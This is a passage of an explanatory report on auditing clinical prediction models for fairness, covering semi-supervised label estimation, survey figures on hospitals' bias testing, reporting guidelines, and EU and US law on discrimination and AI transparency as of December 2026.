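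The emergency medicine review also recommends recording how often staff accept or override alerts for each group of patients. This requires no outcome labels and can begin on the first day of use. In the earlier example of treatment-altered labels, these records could have shown that staff responded less to alerts for group B, which neither the selection rates nor the error rates showed.

### Combining a few labels with many unlabelled records

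Hospitals usually have predictions for every patient and reliable labels for only a few. They can have software produce the missing labels, but automated labels bring errors of their own. Gao and Gronsbell (2026), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, propose a method called Infairness, which uses the unlabelled records to make better use of a small set of expert labels. It works as follows:

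1. Experts label a random sample of records.
2. Within each group, the auditor fits a regression that estimates the probability of the outcome from the model's score, whether the model flagged the patient, and other information such as age or type of insurance.
3. The auditor applies the regression to all the unlabelled records, which gives each patient a probability of having the outcome.
4. The auditor calculates the metric from these probabilities. The true-positive rate, for example, is the sum of the probabilities among flagged patients divided by the sum among all patients.

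A simplified example that uses only the flag shows where the gain comes from. Suppose a group has 10,000 unlabelled records, of which the model has flagged 2,000. Experts label another 200 records, and by chance these include 50 flagged patients instead of the expected 40. Twenty of the 50 flagged patients are ill (40%), as are six of the 150 unflagged patients (4%). The labelled records alone give a true-positive rate of 20/26, or 77%. Infairness corrects for the surplus of flagged patients by applying the two percentages to the full set of records, which gives 800 ill patients among the flagged and 320 among the rest. The true-positive rate is then 800/1,120, or 71%.

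The regression need not be exactly right, because including the score and the flag makes its errors average out in the quantities that the metrics use, at least in large samples. An older method that relies on stronger assumptions did much worse in one of Gao and Gronsbell's simulations. Its 95% intervals contained the true gap only about 70% of the time with 400 labels and less than 40% of the time with 1,000, because the additional labels narrowed the intervals around a biased estimate.

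Gao and Gronsbell tested Infairness on a model that identifies depression from hospital discharge summaries, using 872 labelled and 28,766 unlabelled patients. They found no statistically significant difference in true-positive or false-positive rates between White and non-White patients. Infairness reduced the variance of both estimated differences by at least 43.5%, so the 872 labels gave about as much precision as 1,540 would have without it. The reduction was around half across this audit and another of a chest X-ray model. Confidence intervals shrink less than variance does, so a margin of error of 11 points would fall to about 8, which helps, but not enough for a group with five cases. In a simulation with 100 labels, about 40 of them in the smaller group, Infairness and the other methods all produced intervals that were too narrow.

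The method also assumes that the labelled records are a random sample, either of all patients or within each group, which is rarely true of labels from routine care. If doctors mainly test unflagged patients who look ill, the disease will be more common among those tested than among other unflagged patients. Infairness would then overestimate missed cases and make the model look worse than it is, whereas counting only the recorded cases makes it look better than it is. Weighting can correct for this if the choice of whom to test depended only on information in the record. Otherwise the hospital has to select records at random and pay experts to label them, and where the illness may be missing from the record, it has to test the patients.

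## Hospital practice, reporting guidelines and law

Audits such as Stanford's are voluntary. The best evidence of how common they are comes from a survey of American hospitals.

### What American hospitals report

The American Hospital Association runs a federally funded annual survey of hospitals' information technology. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) analyses two years of answers. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI within their electronic health records, up from 66% in 2023. The association asked these hospitals what share of their models they had evaluated with their own data. The 2024 results cover 1,587 hospitals.

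| Share of hospitals that use predictive AI | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested at least a few models for accuracy | 80% | 82% |
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| **Tested at least a few models for bias** | 73% | 74% |
| **Tested all or most models for bias** | 44% | 57% |
| Evaluated or monitored at least a few models after deployment | not asked | 79% |
| Evaluated or monitored all or most models after deployment | not asked | 58% |

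The share of hospitals that test any of their models for bias hardly changed, but those that do now test more of them. In 2024, 21% answered "don't know", leaving only about 5% that said they had tested none. The chief information officer typically answered for the hospital, so in many hospitals even senior technology staff could not say whether anyone had tested for bias.

The University of Minnesota had earlier reported a lower figure from the same survey. Announcing a study of the 2023 answers, it said that 44% of hospitals had evaluated their models for bias. That matches the share that tested all or most of their models, so the other 56% may include hospitals that tested some.

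The increase came mainly from hospitals that belong to larger systems. Among these, the share testing all or most models for bias rose from 46% to 62%, while among independent hospitals it went from 30% to 31%. A system can test a model once for all its hospitals, which may explain some of the difference. It also means that responses from hospitals in the same system are not fully independent. For-profit hospitals, for example, reported the same rate of testing for accuracy and for bias in 2024 (83%), perhaps because a few chains gave one answer for every hospital they own.

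The survey does not record which metrics hospitals used, which groups they compared or what they found. It explains "model bias" only through the example in the question, "false positive parity across patients from different races, conditions, or other factors". False positive parity is a performance-dependent metric, and a weak one by itself, since a model that flagged nobody would satisfy it. A hospital that had compared only false-positive rates, or only selection rates, could truthfully answer that it had tested for bias.

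The answers also cover nonclinical models. In 2024, 67% of the hospitals used predictive AI for scheduling and 61% for billing. Scheduling models can also be unfair to patients. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* describes software that double-booked the appointments of patients it predicted would miss them. If both patients came, each had less time with a clinician. The health system decided to instead offer patients who were likely to miss appointments flexible times, telehealth visits and help with transport or childcare. The predictions could stay the same, but a group that the model flagged more often would no longer be worse off for it, because a flag now led to help.

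The 74% figure is best treated as an upper estimate. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024, and nobody checked their answers. Chang and colleagues weighted the results by hospital size, ownership and similar characteristics, but hospitals that take governance seriously may still have been more willing to reply. Given how much staff time Stanford's audits took, hospitals that say they have tested most of their models have probably run much lighter checks than Stanford did.

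Later results will have the same limitation. The American Hospital Association (2026) kept the false-positive example in its latest questionnaire. It also combined accuracy, bias and impact in a single row on evaluation after deployment, so a hospital that monitors only accuracy can answer yes. A separate question on generative AI has two different examples of bias, biased text and unequal usefulness across subgroups.

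### Reporting guidelines

Hospitals that buy a model depend partly on what its developers publish. Three international guidelines cover fairness in these publications, but none prescribes a fairness metric or a maximum acceptable gap.

TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a 27-item reporting checklist for studies that develop or evaluate clinical prediction models. It recommends that researchers describe known health inequalities between groups, report performance with confidence intervals for key subgroups, and explain any steps they took to address fairness. The subgroup results are performance-dependent. It also recommends reporting whether the outcome was assessed in the same way in every sociodemographic group, which readers need to know to judge whether the subgroup results are meaningful. In the example of under-recorded illness, accurate reporting of this item would have cast doubt on the perfect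 scores.

STANDING Together (2024) makes 29 recommendations about health datasets, 18 for people who document them and 11 for people who use them. Documentation should describe, for example, who is in the data, who is missing and what biases are known. Users should identify the groups at risk of harm in advance and then compare the model's performance across them, which again requires labels.

FUTURE-AI (2025) is broader, with 30 recommendations under six principles, the first of which is fairness. It recommends that developers look for possible sources of bias at the start of a project, collect the patient attributes needed to examine them, and then evaluate the model for bias and correct it where necessary. Either kind of metric could satisfy the recommendation to evaluate bias.

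The guidelines do not distinguish performance-independent metrics from performance-dependent ones, so researchers have to notice for themselves that the two can disagree. A study could report AUROC by sex, state that it took no other steps on fairness and still comply with the relevant items of TRIPOD+AI. This limit is reasonable because a reporting guideline is meant to let readers see what researchers did, but it means that compliance with TRIPOD+AI is not evidence that a model is fair.

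### Which rules apply in December 2026

Laws on discrimination and on AI are no more specific about metrics, although some of them favour one kind in practice.

| Rule | Position in early December 2026 | Kind of metric it implies |
|---|---|---|
| EU Race Equality Directive | In force | Comparison of results between comparable people, usually performance-independent |
| US rule on discrimination through patient care decision support tools | In force | None; the duty to look for risk depends on a tool's inputs |
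| US ban on unintended racial disparities in federally funded health care | Removed by a 2026 rule | Comparison of a policy's effects, often selection rates |
| US duty to disclose information about predictive tools | In force until 28 December 2026 | Either; the developer chose the fairness measure |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Mainly performance by group |

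### The argument from EU non-discrimination law

EU law prohibits direct discrimination, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, and indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral practice puts one group at a particular disadvantage. Such a practice is still lawful if it serves a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Once a claimant has shown facts that suggest discrimination, the organisation has to prove that it did not discriminate.

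Wachter and colleagues, who divided metrics into bias-preserving and bias-transforming, base their legal argument on these rules. They distinguish formal equality, which requires treating like cases alike, from substantive equality, which also requires reducing disadvantages that society has already created. They argue that EU law pursues substantive equality. It covers unintentional discrimination and permits positive action for disadvantaged groups. Bias-preserving metrics use the recorded labels as a neutral baseline, but substantive equality requires questioning whether those labels are neutral. They conclude that anyone who uses such a metric to make decisions about people in a field with known inequality should have to justify that choice.

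Their preferred test, "conditional demographic disparity", is close to conditional statistical parity. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, an earlier paper of theirs, proposed it as the best match for how the European Court of Justice compares groups. Among people who are alike on a legitimate factor, the auditor compares a group's share of those selected with its share of those not selected. A disparity exists if the group's share of those not selected is larger.

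In the illustrative figures for the cost algorithm, a disparity against Black patients appears only when the comparison is limited to severely ill patients. Across all patients, Black patients made up 17.7% of those flagged and 11.7% of those not flagged. Among severely ill patients, they made up about 22% of those flagged and 26% of those not flagged.

Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) argue in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* that "the law is not a decision tree", because courts decide case by case whom to compare, which factors are legitimate and how large a disadvantage must be to count. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* makes much the same point about judges' discretion, so Wachter and colleagues offer their measure as evidence for a court to consider, not as a replacement for the court's judgement.

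The British employment case Seymour-Smith shows how much discretion courts have in judging a disparity, and no threshold on a metric would have produced its result. Employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job, a condition that 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met in 1985. In 1999 the European Court of Justice said that these figures did not, on their face, show a considerable difference, but that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted for years. It left the decision to the British courts, and the House of Lords found, by a majority, that the disparity was considerable and that the government had justified it.

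Enforcing parity can also create a legal problem. A hospital that set a lower decision threshold for one ethnic group would be treating patients differently because of their ethnicity. Unless this qualified as positive action, it could count as direct discrimination, which is much harder to justify than indirect discrimination.

The EU directives do not mention fairness metrics, so the duty to justify bias-preserving metrics is an interpretation of EU law. An organisation has to justify a practice that disadvantages a group, whichever metric its developers used. Such a practice may be easy to justify where recorded illness differs between groups for sound medical reasons.

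The argument also applies to fewer groups in health care than in employment. The Race Equality Directive explicitly includes health care, and another directive covers sex discrimination in access to services. But the directive on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation applies only to work. Deprivation, which defined the groups in the lung cancer screening example, is not a protected characteristic in any of these directives. National laws often provide more protection than the directives require.

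### Why the four-fifths rule is not the US legal test

Many fairness tools check whether one group's selection rate is at least 80% of another's and call this a test of "disparate impact". The figure comes from the guideline for American employers described earlier, which federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under that guideline, a smaller difference could still count if it was statistically and practically significant, and a larger one might not if it was based on small numbers.

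Two examples show why the exceptions are necessary. If a model flags 20 of 100 patients in group A and 15 of 100 in group B, the ratio is 75%, which fails the rule, but the difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.35). If it flags 2,000 of 10,000 patients in group A and 1,700 of 10,000 in group B, the ratio is 85%, which passes, although the difference is far too large to be due to chance.

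Disparate impact in employment law is an argument with three steps:

1. The claimant shows that a particular practice causes a significant disparity.
2. The employer can defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business.
3. The claimant can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt.

The 80% ratio applies only to the first step of a disparate impact case, where courts also consider statistical significance. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) therefore criticise computer scientists for treating a rule of thumb as the law.

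The rule is also harder to apply in a hospital because a flag may be a benefit or a burden. Suppose a model flags 2% of group A and 3% of group B. If flagged patients receive extra care, group A is worse off and the ratio is 67%, which clearly fails the rule. If flagged patients receive an unpleasant restriction, group B is worse off. The favourable result is then to remain unflagged, as 98% of group A and 97% of group B do, so the ratio is 99%, which passes.

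The cost algorithm shows that the rule can be a poor test of the legal question. Its selection rates suggested an adverse impact on White patients, but using a different label greatly reduced the bias against Black patients. The third step concerns practical alternatives of this kind, so a court would learn more from comparing the labels than from the ratio of selection rates.

### US rules on discrimination

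Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, rather than employment law, is the main statute on discrimination by race, colour or national origin in how hospitals treat patients. It applies to organisations that receive federal money, including almost every hospital. The Supreme Court has interpreted the statute itself as prohibiting only intentional discrimination, but regulations from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) also prohibited practices with a discriminatory effect. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2001, private individuals have not been able to sue under the rule on discriminatory effects, so only the government has been able to enforce it.

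HHS has abandoned the use of disparate impact to determine discrimination. *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026), a brief by the health policy organisation KFF, describes the change as part of a final rule issued that year. The Education Department made a similar change for schools in July. According to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), the department will no longer treat a policy that disproportionately harms one group as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional.

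This reduces the legal importance of both kinds of metric. Previously, a gap in selection rates or in missed cases could have been the basis of a federal complaint under Title VI even if nobody had intended it. Such a gap may still help to prove intent, since courts accept statistics as one kind of evidence for it. A hospital that knew of a large gap and kept using the model would be in a weaker position than one that did not know, but a court would still need more than the gap to infer intent.

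A second rule, which HHS issued in 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, directly regulates the use of "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers everything from paper flowcharts to neural networks. Hospitals must not discriminate through these tools on the basis of race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. Since May 2025 they have also had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use inputs that measure any of these characteristics, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of those tools.

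The duty to look for risk therefore depends on a model's inputs, whereas both kinds of fairness metric measure its outputs. Almost every clinical prediction model uses age or sex, so the duty covers most models. But it can lead hospitals to check the wrong characteristics. The cost algorithm used age and sex but not race, so a hospital would have had to list it, but could then have checked it for bias by age and sex alone. A model that used none of the listed characteristics would fall outside the duty, even if race could be inferred from its inputs, though the general prohibition would still apply.

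The regulation does not specify how to measure discrimination or what counts as a reasonable effort to reduce it. Section 1557 also borrows its protection against racial discrimination from Title VI. The end of disparate impact under Title VI therefore makes it unclear how far a hospital can now be liable under Section 1557 for a racial disparity it did not intend.

### US rules on transparency

A hospital can assess a purchased model more easily if it knows how the developer built and tested it. In 2024, ONC, the federal office that sets certification standards for health record software, issued new requirements for decision support (ONC, 2024). From January 2025, certified software that included a predictive tool had to give users access to 31 "source attributes", sometimes called a model card. These covered the tool's purpose, its training data, how the developer had tried to make it fair,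 and measures of its validity and fairness in test data.

ONC did not say which fairness measure to use. One developer could report selection rates by race and another could report AUROC by sex, so a hospital might not be able to compare their products. Developers could also mark some items as unavailable, including the one on fairness in external data. Even so, a hospital could use the fairness items to question a developer before buying a model.

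ONC is now withdrawing these requirements. According to ASTP/ONC's summary, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, it proposed in December 2025 to remove 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria and revise seven. The deletions included the model card. The final rule removes only 14 criteria, but it still removes the model card. It takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to GAO's official review, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, and the disclosure duties remain formally in force until then.

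The commentary *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) summarises ONC's reasons for the deletion: clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the nondiscrimination rule. A large majority of public comments opposed the deletion. Some pointed out that the cards were meant for the hospital teams that buy and oversee software, so low use at the bedside was a poor measure of the cards' value.

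That objection is persuasive, particularly because the remaining rules depend on the same information. Many decision support tools fall outside the FDA's review, and a hospital can hardly reduce the risk of discrimination from a tool whose inputs and test results it doesn't know. In 2024, 80% of hospitals that used predictive AI had models from the company that supplied their health record system. After 28 December these hospitals will have to obtain the information by contract, as Nonalgorithmic advises, or test the models themselves. Both options are likely to be hardest for independent hospitals, fewer than a third of which test most of their models for bias. The same rule also ends developers' duty to apply risk management to their predictive tools.

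### The EU AI Act

The EU is moving slowly towards more disclosure. The AI Act of 2024 places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, but *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment has postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses, including triage of emergency patients and decisions by public authorities about who is eligible for health care services. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices that require assessment by an outside body, they will apply from 2 August 2028. Until the relevant date, EU hospitals that use clinical prediction models still have to comply with existing law on medical devices, data protection and discrimination.

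Two of the postponed duties are relevant to fairness audits. Developers will have to examine their training and test data for biases that could harm people's health, affect their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps against any they find. They will also have to state in the instructions for use, where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

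The second duty calls for performance-dependent results. The first is broader and comes closer than any of the US rules to requiring a check on the labels. A developer who trained a model on diagnoses would have to consider whether doctors had missed more illness in one group than in another. Because the first duty refers to unlawful discrimination, it also matters how courts compare groups, and selection rates among similar patients may be the more relevant evidence for that comparison.

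The Act sets no maximum gap between groups and no minimum performance for any group. Technical standards are supposed to add more detail, and delays in writing them were one of the main reasons for the postponement.
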